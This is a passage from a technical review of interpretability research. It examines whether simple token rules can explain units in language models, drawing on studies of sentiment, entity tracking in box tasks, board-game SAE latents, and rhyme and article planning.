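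A running total could produce the same result, because the negative words in the description of a bad event would still count during the remark. Consistent with this, replacing the sarcastic remark with an openly negative one changed the final reading by less than 0.15 in 81.5 percent of cases, which suggests that the event mattered much more than the remark. A useful control would be a neutral remark, such as "It's Tuesday", after both kinds of event. If the reading fell just as far, irony would not explain the drop.

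The reading is also unusual in that it compares the model's final layer with the output vectors of 50 positive and 50 negative words. It therefore comes close to measuring whether the model is about to write a positive or a negative word, which can differ from the sentiment of the text so far.

There is less evidence about sentiment latents in SAEs. Ordinary SAE latents can't be negative, so a single latent can't represent praise with positive values and complaint with negative ones. *AbsTopK* (2025) argues that such SAEs either split the scale into two latents or lose one side, and proposes latents that can be negative. One latent that *SAE-SSV* (2025) selects for steering is labelled as criticism of content or performances. This is broader than a list of adjectives, but a label alone is weak evidence of what a latent tracks.

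*UNMASK* (2026), a related paper on text classifiers, lists ten features for each of two film-review datasets, and every one is a pattern of sentiment words, such as "stupid" and "crap". There seems to be no published test of SAE sentiment latents on negation or irony.

### What a word list leaves unexplained

For the 2017 neuron, the figure of at least 84 percent applies only to its sign at the end of a review. A fairer comparison would fit a word list to the neuron's activation at every position. The list should also give less weight to older words, because Radford and colleagues think their model concentrates on the last few sentences. A simple version is a running total that fades:

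s(t) = λ s(t − 1) + w(xₜ)

Here w(xₜ) is the score of the current word or n-gram, and λ sets how quickly older scores fade, as for slow latents. This rule can be active at a comma, and it gives more weight to the later half of a "but" sentence. With enough n-grams, it can also handle common negations. It would probably explain most of what a sentiment unit does in ordinary reviews, where few sentences depend on anything subtler.

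The part of a unit's activation that a local token rule can't explain might still be noise. To show that it reflects meaning, researchers would need to see the activation change when the situation changes but the evaluative words don't. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) describes tests of this kind for directions that track emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the number of milligrams varies between prompts. Activations along the emotion directions changed with the dose, even though the researchers measured them at the colon just before the model's reply.

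A word list could store a score for each number, but the same number can be alarming as a dose and harmless as a step count. In reviews, "the battery lasted ten hours" is praise for most laptops, while "the repair took ten hours" is a complaint, though neither sentence contains a word that is inherently good or bad. A long enough n-gram list could score both sentences correctly, so the test would need many products and quantities in combinations that were not used to fit the list. If the unit still matched readers' judgements on these new combinations while the list did no better than chance, vocabulary would no longer plausibly explain the unit's behaviour.

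## Entity tracking: which object is where

A list of scored words can reproduce much of what a sentiment unit does, but it can't track which object is where. After "The key is in Box A. Move the key to Box B. Move the key to Box C," the key is in Box C. If the last two sentences change places, the key ends up in Box B, although the words are the same. Following such changes is called entity tracking, and researchers often test it with the box task. The model reads what is in each box, then a series of operations, and has to complete a sentence such as "Box B contains the".

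Suppose a unit is active whenever the key is in Box B, and two versions of a text use the same words in a different order, so that the key ends up in Box B in only one. A bag-of-words rule gives both versions the same total. A skip-gram rule that requires "key" earlier in the text and "Box B" at the current position predicts that the unit fires in both. An n-gram table would have to store whole texts, and seven objects can be arranged in seven boxes, one per box, in 5,040 ways before any are moved. A better rule finds the last sentence that mentions the key and reads off the box, but it fails when an instruction such as "Swap the contents of Box A and Box B" moves the key without naming it.

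A short program that keeps a table of the boxes and updates it after every sentence would get all of these right. The state is therefore easy to describe, though not as a list of tokens. But most evidence so far suggests that language models don't contain anything like that table.

Models are good at the task. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) used short stories in which people carry objects between rooms or other places. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were almost always right, however many objects moved. Human readers who had to write down the answer were right 87 percent of the time on the simplest stories and 65 percent on the hardest ones they saw. The models could also track objects with made-up names, so they weren't relying on which things usually go where. The comparison is a little unfair to the humans, who read each story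 under a time limit before they saw the question, while attention lets a model go back to the text as it answers.

### Labels that tie a pair together

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied a version without any changes of state. Alice lives in the capital of France, Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the question is which city Bob lives in. The model has to connect Bob with Thailand and not with France, which is known as binding. They proposed that the model gives both members of a pair a matching label, in the form of a vector that it adds to the activations:

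activation at the name = f(name) + b(k)

activation at the country = g(country) + c(k)

Here k is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. The vectors f and g depend only on the word, and b and c depend only on the pair. When the question mentions Bob, the model looks up the country whose label matches Bob's.

Averaging over many texts removes the influence of particular words, so the average activation at the second country minus the average at the first estimates c(1) − c(0). Feng and Steinhardt added this difference to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the labels without changing the words. They did the same for the names. The table shows how often LLaMA-30b still gave the answer that was correct for the original text.

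| Labels swapped on | Question about first name | Question about second name |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Countries and names | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Countries and names, with random vectors | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The fourth row is the most convincing. If the first swap had simply damaged the activations, a second one would not have repaired them.

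The labels also carry over between tasks. In a version with three pairs, labels taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 percent accuracy, compared with 88 percent for the task's own labels and about 31 percent for random vectors. However, Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model binds words differently.

A label means something like "second pair" and contains no information about Bob or Thailand. The model represents the fact that Bob lives in Thailand's capital by giving Bob and Thailand matching labels. This match is a relation between positions, like the repetition that one of Foote and colleagues' neurons responds to.

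### Stepping along the list

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for what distinguishes one label from the next. Their texts list seven boxes with one object each, starting with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the activations at the box's name in the question. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the boxes appeared in list order along one direction.

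They then moved the activation for the first box along this direction:

x* = x + α Bᵀ(Bx + βv)

B projects the activation x onto the few directions found by the analysis, and Bᵀ turns the result back into a full vector. β is the number of steps, v is the step size, and α scales the whole change. With one step, the model answered that Box Z contains the stone, and with two steps it answered the map. Three steps gave the map again instead of the coat, the fourth object in the list. Four, five and six steps gave the fifth, sixth and seventh objects, as expected. Dai and colleagues explain the repeat by saying that each place in the list occupies a range along the direction, so a step sometimes stays within a range or jumps over one.

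A unit aligned with this direction would have the same value for the first box in any text, whatever the box contained. A simple counting rule might predict that value well, but the unit would not represent "Box Z contains the coffee". *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar subspace (a small set of directions) for relations between entities. The subspace kept its overall structure when the sentences were shuffled.

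### Looking back for the answer

Matching labels doesn't yet produce a word. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out the remaining steps on stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink:

1. At the word for each drink, the model stores the order labels of the character and the container, together with a label for the drink itself, such as "second drink".
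2. When the question arrives, the model copies the labels of the character and container in question to the last token.
3. Attention matches these copies with the stored ones and brings back the drink's label.
4. A second lookup uses that label to fetch the drink's name.

Prakash and colleagues tested the last two steps with patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from a run on another text. In one example, the correct answer is "coffee", the second drink in the story. The other text reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses different drinks, and its answer is "tea", the first drink. They copied the activation at the final colon from the second text into the first. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 pairs of texts they tried. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer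 to "beer", the first drink in the original story, which isn't the correct answer to either text, so at those layers the activation must carry something like "first drink" and not yet a word.

Order alone is not enough in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of 20 groups and found that the positional signal controlled the answer at both ends of the list but accounted for only about 20 percent of the model's behaviour in the middle. They identified two further signals by choosing texts in which each signal leads to a different answer. In the original text, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is about Tim. In the other text, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. Patching the last token from the other text into the original can have three results:

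| What the patched activation carries | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| The second pair | jam |
| The pair that contains Ann | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |

A model needs the pointer, even though it seems redundant, to answer questions like "Who loves tea?" In "Tim loves tea", the model can't store anything about tea at "Tim" because attention can't use later tokens. A formula that combined all three signals had 95 percent agreement with the models' predictions. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, so even a perfect rule for the order signal would leave out much of what determines the answer.

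### What happens when objects move

No object moves in any of these experiments. If one did, a model that keeps a running table of locations would have to update its labels, while a model that works out locations when the question arrives could leave them unchanged.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, compared these possibilities on texts with seven boxes and operations that put, remove or move objects. They trained linear probes on CodeLlama-13B's residual stream at the last token before the answer. One set of probes predicted which box held each of 100 objects, which should be possible if the model keeps a table. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes were right less than 30 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent for guessing. Another set predicted only whether an object was in the box in the question, and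 was right nearly 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant sentences in parallel once it has identified which box matters. If it instead worked through the operations one by one in successive layers, the earlier contents of a box should have become readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but they didn't.

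The gap between the two sets of probes is weaker evidence than it appears. Just before the answer, the objects in the box are also the words the model is about to write, so the second set could succeed by detecting the coming answer. A linear probe could also miss a table that the model stores in a more complicated form. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with nonlinear components did substantially better in a competition to locate variables inside language models. However, Tang and colleagues also looked elsewhere, including in the sentences that describe the operations, and found no updated states there.

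Their results on removal are stronger evidence. On reading "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model marks the word "jar" with a tag that later makes "jar" a less likely answer. Erasing the tag at "jar" in the early layers brought the jar back into the answer. Erasing the corresponding information at the box number had no such effect. The tag that matters therefore marks the jar as removed without regard to the box, which should cause errors that a table would never make. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three such cases and counted how often the model wrongly left out the object:

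| Case | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and the text removes one pill | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach and then puts it into another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag fixed 66 percent of the smaller model's failures in the first case and 73 percent in the second, but only 24 percent in the third, where the model also has to get the order of the operations right. The larger model makes fewer of these errors and almost none of the third kind. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

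A local rule could probably also capture the tag. The tag sits on the removed object's own word, so "the word after 'Remove the'" should predict it fairly well. If so, what the model computes in advance is easy for a local rule to capture, and the computation that depends on the whole text doesn't happen until the question.

### Redirecting the lookup

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion for swaps. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text swaps the contents of R and S and asks what is in R. They argue that the model keeps the original labels but changes the lookup, replacing R's label, 0, with S's label, 1, and so retrieving the sock, which was originally labeled 1.

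Patching the activation at the end of the swap sentence mainly affected the answer for the box in question. It should have changed the answers for every box if the model had updated them all right after the swap. Patching the activation at the final colon had a larger effect that was more consistent across the boxes.

In Gemma2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer correctly 89 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the whole model and 34 percent for random sets of 38 heads. One group of these heads seems to select which location the model attends to. Oh and Demberg replaced the group's attention pattern with the pattern from a text with the boxes in the opposite order. This raised the model's score for "rabbit", the object at the newly selected location, by 6.79. When the pattern came from a text with the same order but different objects, the score for that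 text's answer rose by only 0.26. The attention pattern therefore carries a location and hardly any information about the object there.

They also changed the labels inside these heads. Changing the label in the query moved attention to the other object by 2.66 on a logarithmic scale. Changing the label in the keys as well cancelled this shift almost entirely, leaving −0.12, as one would expect if the heads compare labels. In the Llama models, however, changing the query had little effect, and the two changes did not cancel out. The two model families may store the information differently, or simple averages may be a poor estimate of Llama's labels.

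Oh and Demberg say their results agree with those of Tang and colleagues, and on the main point they do. But the studies describe different kinds of update. A removal marks the object before any question is asked, regardless of the box, while a swap changes which object the model looks up for a particular box. Oh and Demberg tested only swaps and left the other operations to future work, so it isn't clear that one mechanism handles both.

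### One router for pictures, beliefs and the past

An object can also have different properties in different contexts without anything moving. A cup may be blue in reality, green in a painting and red in someone's memory. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) proposes that models handle this with a slot that holds a value, such as a colour, and a router that selects which context to read it from.

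To find the router, they trained a small set of directions so that swapping the projections of two texts' activations onto those directions would switch the answer from one context to the other. In Qwen2.5-3B, swapping along one direction switched the answer in 88 percent of new cases, along two in 97 percent, and along four in all of them. Swapping along the difference between the two contexts' average activations switched it in 58 percent, the same as a random direction.

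Directions trained on one type of context, such as "if things were different", also worked on others, such as beliefs and the past. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is the effect of directions trained on the right context, the transferred directions scored 0.73 in Qwen, 0.89 in Pythia and 0.71 in Falcon3. Steele and colleagues had set 0.7 in advance as the threshold for a shared mechanism. Falcon3 barely passed, and its individual training runs ranged from 0.66 to 0.74.

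These results are in some tension with the earlier ones. Feng and Steinhardt got almost perfect control from simple averages, which were useless in the study by Steele and colleagues. One likely reason is that Feng and Steinhardt changed the activations in every layer at once, while Steele and colleagues changed a single layer, but the two studies also looked for different things. Accounts of beliefs also differ. Prakash and colleagues describe a belief as identified by the order of the characters and objects, whereas Steele and colleagues treat it as one more context, like a painting. Steele and colleagues regard the two as stages of the same process.

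They do agree with the other 2026 studies that the model rereads values when they are needed. In scenes with two objects, the colours of the object just mentioned were only 7 to 9 percentage points easier to read from the model's activations than the colours of the other object. This advantage disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler.

Even a single value may not have a single place. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen a rule for sorting objects by colour, then trained one set of directions to change the colour that the model reported. These directions changed the report every time and never changed the result of the sorting rule. A second set, trained on the sorting result, changed that result every time and the reported colour in 32 percent of cases. A unit that seems to mean "the cup is green" might therefore affect what the model says about the cup and not what it infers from the colour.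 (The separation was less clean in Falcon3, where the first set also changed the sorting result about half of the time.)

### Fitting a rule to the wrong unit

A researcher might fit a rule to one neuron on box texts and get a low score. If the relevant information lies along a direction that involves many neurons, even a perfect description of the boxes would score low on that neuron.

This effect can be large, as an invented example shows. A vector has 1,024 entries that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, for reasons unrelated to the pair. Going from "first pair" to "second pair" moves the vector by 6 units, spread evenly over all entries, so each entry changes by 6/√1,024, or about 0.19. The best threshold on one entry tells the two pairs apart 54 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent for a threshold on the projection onto the direction of the shift.

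SAEs have not done well on order labels, although they are meant to solve this problem by finding the directions that matter. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes multiple-choice questions for which the model seems to compute the position of the right answer before the answer itself. The test patches only the part of the activation that a method identifies as the position and checks whether the model's answer changes accordingly. The table gives the success rates in the best layer.

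| What the test patched | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A subspace trained for this purpose | 93% | 91% |
| Selected entries of the vector | 84% | 73% |
| The whole vector | 77% | 68% |
| Selected SAE latents | 65% | 65% |

The trained subspace has an advantage because its training used the hypothesis about position, but the entries and latents were also selected using that hypothesis. The latents did worse than the vector's plain entries, which they were meant to improve on. These scores are for whole sets of latents, so a single latent would presumably do no better. The benchmark had only about 100 examples for this task, but the latents also came last on a second set of questions.

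If the model works out the contents of Box B only when asked, no unit will mean "the key is in Box B" at the tokens right after the move, however good the SAE is. At the end of the question, a unit with that meaning would be hard to distinguish from one that predicts the word "key". A unit could also stand for different things in different texts, as *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) suggests for some latents that are active on many tokens.

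Rules could do much better if they were fitted to something other than single neurons. One could fit a counting rule to the projection onto the order direction that Dai and colleagues found, and a matching rule to the attention heads that compare labels. Together, the two rules might describe the computation fairly simply, even if every rule for a single neuron failed. Nobody seems to have tried this on the box task.

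### Latents that do carry a state

The clearest examples of latents that track object positions come from board games. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs on each of two models, one that had learned chess from lists of moves and one for Othello. One chess latent is active when the player to move has a knight on f3. Another is active when a rook threatens a queen anywhere on the board.

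They measured in two ways how well the latents capture the position of the pieces. For coverage, they found the latent that best matched each possible fact of the form "this piece is on this square", and averaged the F1 scores. For reconstruction, they collected all latents that indicate a fact with a precision of at least 0.95, then predicted the fact whenever any of them was active. The table shows the best results.

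| Game and measure | SAE on an untrained model | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Together, the latents encode most of the board, but the best single latent for a fact typically matches it only moderately well. Many latents probably respond to a common arrangement of several pieces. Such a latent can reliably indicate that a knight is on f3 when it is active, but it stays inactive in the many positions where the knight is there and the other pieces are arranged differently. The rule "there is a knight on f3" would therefore describe that latent poorly, even though it would describe the group well.

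The linear probes also show that these models keep the whole board readable during the game, unlike the models in the box experiments. The difference may come from what the models have to predict. In chess or Othello, any square can affect which moves are legal, so the board is useful at every turn. In a text about boxes, the contents of Box B don't affect most of the words that follow, and the model can still look up the original sentences. Tang and colleagues suggest a related reason: their operations name the objects they move, so the model can find the answer without updating anything. Oh and Demberg tested swaps, which don't name the objects, and still found no updated table, but their texts contained at most two swaps. Longer chains of swaps would be a better test, because a model that doesn't update as it reads would have more work to do when it reaches the question.

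## Latents that represent a word the model has yet to write

In the box task, the answer is usually the next word, so a unit that represents it may only be predicting the next token. Rhyming couplets avoid this problem because a model can select a rhyming word at the end of the first line and write it half a dozen words later. If a unit represents that word before the model writes it, a local token rule can't match on the word, because it isn't in the text yet.

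*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides this kind of planning into two stages. In forward planning, activations at an earlier position encode properties of a later word. In backward planning, the model uses those activations to choose the words in between so that the later word fits.

Forward planning can occur without backward planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and ablating that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes that this is backward planning only if the representation also leads the model to write "is", but the model would write "is" before the name of any capital.

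### "Rabbit" at the line break

The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, the researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan. They expected it to write word by word and to combine two influences at the end of the line, one favouring words that rhyme and the other words that make sense.

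Researchers found latents for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", that were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Latents for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated them there. The "rabbit" latents then fed into others that promoted "rabbit" just before the model wrote it. All these latents belong to a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent can contribute to the outputs of several later feed-forward layers.

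When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" latents at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed, since a comparison with "like" suits a rabbit better than a habit. The researchers traced the word "like" back through the model and found that the same "rabbit" latents promoted latents that are active before phrases such as "like a", which is evidence of backward planning. They also injected a latent for "green" from another poem, and the model wrote a line that made sense and ended in "green" but no longer rhymed. Steering at any position other than the line break had no effect on the last word.

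They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. For example, when they injected "green" after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the published "rabbit" examples ends in "a timid hare", which suggests the latent represents the animal as well as the word.

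The researchers found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder lacked latents for some words or the model didn't always plan.

The "green" latent fires on the word "green", including misspellings of it, in many kinds of text, so it isn't specific to planning. A token table would predict most of its firings, but not the one at the line break.

### A latent for rhymes with "night"

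Maar and colleagues found a similar latent in Gemma 2 9B, an openly available model. Latent 5862 of a public SAE for the residual stream at layer 20 fires on words that rhyme with "night". In couplets with this rhyme, it also fires on the line break after the first line but not after the second, when the model has no further rhyme to plan. The pattern held in a sample of 100 couplets.

A simple local rule for this latent is a list of all words that rhyme with "night". The table shows this rule applied to an invented couplet, "The lantern gave a steady light / And kept us company all night", on the assumption that the latent behaves as it did in the sample.

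| Token | Latent 5862 | Word list predicts |
|---|---|---|
| lantern | nothing | nothing |
| light | fires | firing |
| line break after "light" | fires | nothing |
| company | nothing | nothing |
| night | fires | firing |
| line break after "night" | nothing | nothing |

The rule has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so its F1 is 0.80. It would score much higher on ordinary text. Suppose the latent fires 1,000 times, 990 on rhyming words and 10 at line breaks in poems. The rule's F1 would then be above 0.99, even though it misses every firing that the model could use for planning. A researcher who searched for interesting units by their low scores would miss this one.

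If the rule also predicts a firing at every line break that follows a word on the list, it gets the first break right but wrongly predicts a firing at the second, because "night" is on the list too. The latent should fire only if the previous line did not end in the same rhyme, so the rule has to check that ending, and at the second break "light" is eight tokens back. A token graph also can't store a condition that requires something to be absent, just as it couldn't store the exception for Twitter addresses.

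A short program that checks the last word of each line could predict when the latent fires in couplets, but it might not capture what the latent represents. In a poem with alternating rhymes, the third line rhymes with the first. If the first line ends in "light" and the second in "stone", a latent for the coming rhyme with "light" should fire at the line break after "stone". A program designed for couplets would not predict that activation. The difference would be easy to test, but the published examples are all couplets.

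Attention might also copy the sound of the last word onto the next token without any planning. That would explain why the latent fires after "light", but it should then fire similarly after "night". The latent does not fire after the second line, so simple copying is a poor explanation.

Maar and colleagues also tested whether the latent's direction can change the rhyme. They used the line "In silence, the strongest hearts sometimes softly weep", which the model normally continues with a line ending in "keep". At the line break, they added the direction of latent 5862 and subtracted the direction of latent 14069, which fires on words that rhyme with "deep". The model then produced a rhyme with "night" in 832 of 1,000 attempts. One of these lines was "For dreams that vanished in the lonely, darkest night."

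This effect is large, but it comes from one prompt. It also combines two latents, so it doesn't show how much latent 5862 contributes by itself. Ablating that latent in couplets that already rhyme with "night" would show more directly whether the model relies on it.

In Llama 3.1 8B, a latent for the same rhyme (latent 63080 at layer 25) fires on the same kind of words as the Gemma latent, but at the line break it fires about as weakly as it does on words with other rhymes. Steering at the line break doesn't work well in Llama either. A word list would fit the Llama latent better than the Gemma latent, but anyone who looked only at the words in their strongest examples would probably give both the same label.

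The Gemma model seems to retrieve the rhyme when it is about to write it, much as models retrieve an object's location in the box task. Two attention heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break throughout the second line, but they mostly affect the output near the end of the second line. In four couplets, setting only these heads' activations to their values under steering reproduced 59 to 93 percent of the steering effect.

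Latent 5862 represents a rhyme rather than a particular word like "rabbit". Open models may plan particular words less strongly. Maar and colleagues tried to steer a couplet towards "night" or "light", which rhyme. Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma 3 27B.

### Choosing "a" or "an"

Planning one word ahead is easier to test. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to write "an" first, so it must predict at least how the next word begins. A comment quoted in a discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* on the forum LessWrong gives a similar example, in which Claude has to predict "astronomer" to write "An".

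*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tested whether five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, choose the right article for a noun they have yet to write. It used descriptions of 108 professions and 350 other nouns, of which 353 need "a" and 105 need "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77 percent of the time, so the researchers measured recall for each article separately. Every model had a recall above 80 percent for "a". The two smallest models never predicted "an", the 4B and 8B models did better, and only the 14B model had a recall above 80 percent for "an".

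The researchers looked for transcoder latents that could explain this. They chose those that were active at the word "is" and either promoted the expected noun or had it in at least five of their ten strongest example texts. Setting these latents to zero made the models less likely to write "an" where they had previously done so correctly. Multiplying them by five where the models had failed to write "an" made it much more likely, including in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect when the noun needed "a", probably because the models tend to write "a" anyway.

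As a control, they did the same to equal numbers of randomly chosen active latents. Zeroing these latents sometimes made the models worse, but multiplying them didn't help.

An "accountant" latent might promote "an" directly because the two words often occur together. To check this, the researchers changed latents like this one while keeping all others fixed, and the effect was much smaller. Most of the effect therefore passes through later latents, including some that promote "an". They also strengthened the noun latents in unrelated children's stories. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it, so the noun latents don't promote an article in every context.

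The researchers remark that these latents seem to represent the planned word whether or not the model is planning. The "green" latent in Claude fits this description. One of the two search criteria favours latents that respond to the word itself, but the researchers made the remark after examining latents by hand.

In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", an "accountant" latent is easy for a local rule to predict at "accountant" and hard to predict at "is". The latent might fire at "is" without any planning, because the preceding words already describe an accountant. The evidence for planning is that changing the latent changes whether the model writes "a" or "an" next.

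Mid-sized models may have the right latents without activating them reliably. When the 4B and 8B models failed to write "an", they had far fewer active noun latents than when they succeeded. The 14B model had many active noun latents in both cases.

In a related task, there are 5 dogs, 4 of them leave, and the model has to continue "Now there". The right answer is "is 1", so the verb depends on a number that comes after it. Qwen-3 models with at least 8 billion parameters always chose "is" correctly, while smaller ones produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". The smaller models could do the subtraction but didn't use the result to choose the verb.

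Maar and colleagues tried a similar task on Gemma 3 27B. In one question, 4 of 7 keys were lost. Steering at the question mark towards an answer of 1 made the model write "is" instead of "are" in 93 percent of cases and "1" instead of "3" in 58 percent. When the researchers put "is" into the text themselves, the model never answered "1", so the steering must have changed more than the verb. The effect was unusually strong on this question; on average, steering changed the answer from 3 to 1 only 9 percent of the time. Steering from 1 to 3 changed the verb in 53 percent of cases but never changed the number, as if it had affected the grammar without affecting the planned answer.

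*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found weaker results in Spanish, where the model has to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun. Few noun latents were active, and changing them had little effect. Pre-training may also do little to encourage planning, because the model always receives the correct earlier words. Even if it fails to predict "an", the training text supplies that word before the model predicts "accountant".

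### Weak planning in Qwen's couplets

The same study gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines of couplets. The 14B model completed about 60 percent of them with an exact rhyme. To test whether it planned these rhymes, the researchers suppressed the latents for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The model then used the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

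Steering also changed the words in the middle of the line, but those changes didn't make the new rhyme noticeably more likely. The researchers removed the last word from both the original lines and the lines written under steering, then had the model fill it in while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about as often in both cases.

The models appear to start the second line without much preparation. Near the end of that line, a group of latents that usually fire shortly before a line of poetry ends causes the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. When the researchers activated these latents early, all but the smallest model produced a rhyme more than two words sooner than usual. Setting the latents to strongly negative values made the models mostly fail to rhyme.

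Some latents do seem to be involved in planning over a shorter distance. One promotes "night" a few words before the model writes it, so that the model can write "in the night". In a children's story, strengthening this latent turned "She saw a cat and started to follow it" into "She saw a cat in the night". But even in the 14B model, only about 10 percent of the steered texts were coherent and contained the chosen word, with the words before it changed to fit. Planning increased with size across these models, so today's much larger models may plan further ahead.

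### Why the studies disagree

Maar and colleagues, by contrast, found planning in all 23 models they tested, starting at 1 billion parameters. They used ten groups of rhyming words and computed the average activation at the end of first lines from each group. To change the rhyme from group 1 to group 2, they added

s = 1.5 × (average for group 2 − average for group 1)

to the residual stream at one position. With "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" as the first line, Gemma 2 9B normally ended its second line with "sing". Under steering towards rhymes with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

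Steering worked at the last word of the first line in every model. At the line break, it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found nearly the same thing when they tested 14 Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. They copied activations from a text with a different rhyme into the original text at a single token, in all layers. The table shows how often the model then used the other text's rhyme.

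| Model | Changed at last word | Changed at line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Ma and Rui conclude that only Gemma 3 27B forms a plan at the line break and that the other models rely on the rhyme word throughout. They didn't test Gemma 2. The two studies therefore agree on most of the facts and differ mainly over whether a change at the last word is evidence of planning.

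Steering the activations at the last word of a line shows that the model uses that word's sound, but not when it selects a rhyme. Changing those activations in an early layer is almost the same as changing the word in the input. If the change turns "wing" into something that rhymes with "night", any model that can rhyme should end the next line with a word like "light", even if it doesn't select that word until the last moment.

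Maar and colleagues have better evidence from a second test. They removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. For example, "light" is a natural ending for "Soaring above bathed in a golden". Every model filled in a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, and did so about as often for lines written under steering, where the intended rhyme was the new one, as for ordinary lines. The earlier words in the second line must therefore carry some information about the rhyme. Some of that information could come from a shared topic, since words like "night", "light" and "bright" have related meanings, but the study also covered rhyme groups whose words are less closely related, such as words that rhyme with "sing".

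The Qwen study looked for the same effect but kept the first line and continued to steer the model, so the model still had information about which rhyme it needed. With this information, it can find a suitable word after many different beginnings, which makes a small amount of preparation hard to detect. Without the first line, any preparation can raise the score above chance. Both studies included the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen3, so the choice of models doesn't explain the difference in results.

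The results for "a" and "an" differ for a similar reason. Maar and colleagues counted any shift towards the right article under steering, and found one in every model. The Qwen study counted only cases where the model ranked the right article first. A small model could easily become more likely to write "an" and still rank "a" higher. The larger comparison also used easier questions, because the researchers kept only those that at least two of three small models could answer and began each prompt with one example of "a" and one of "an".

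Probes would make planning look even more common. Ma and Rui trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from activations at the line break. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, these probes did clearly better than probes at the next token, although changing the activations at the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports a similar gap in stories. In Llama-3 8B, a probe could often predict which animal the next sentence would introduce, with an F1 of 0.6 to 0.7. But replacing the activations at the probed position with those from a story about another animal made the model switch to that animal less than 10 percent of the time.

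A real effect at the line break doesn't mean the whole plan is stored there. When Maar and colleagues stopped Gemma 3 27B from attending to the line break, it could still plan and rhyme well using the last word before the break. It failed only when they blocked both positions.

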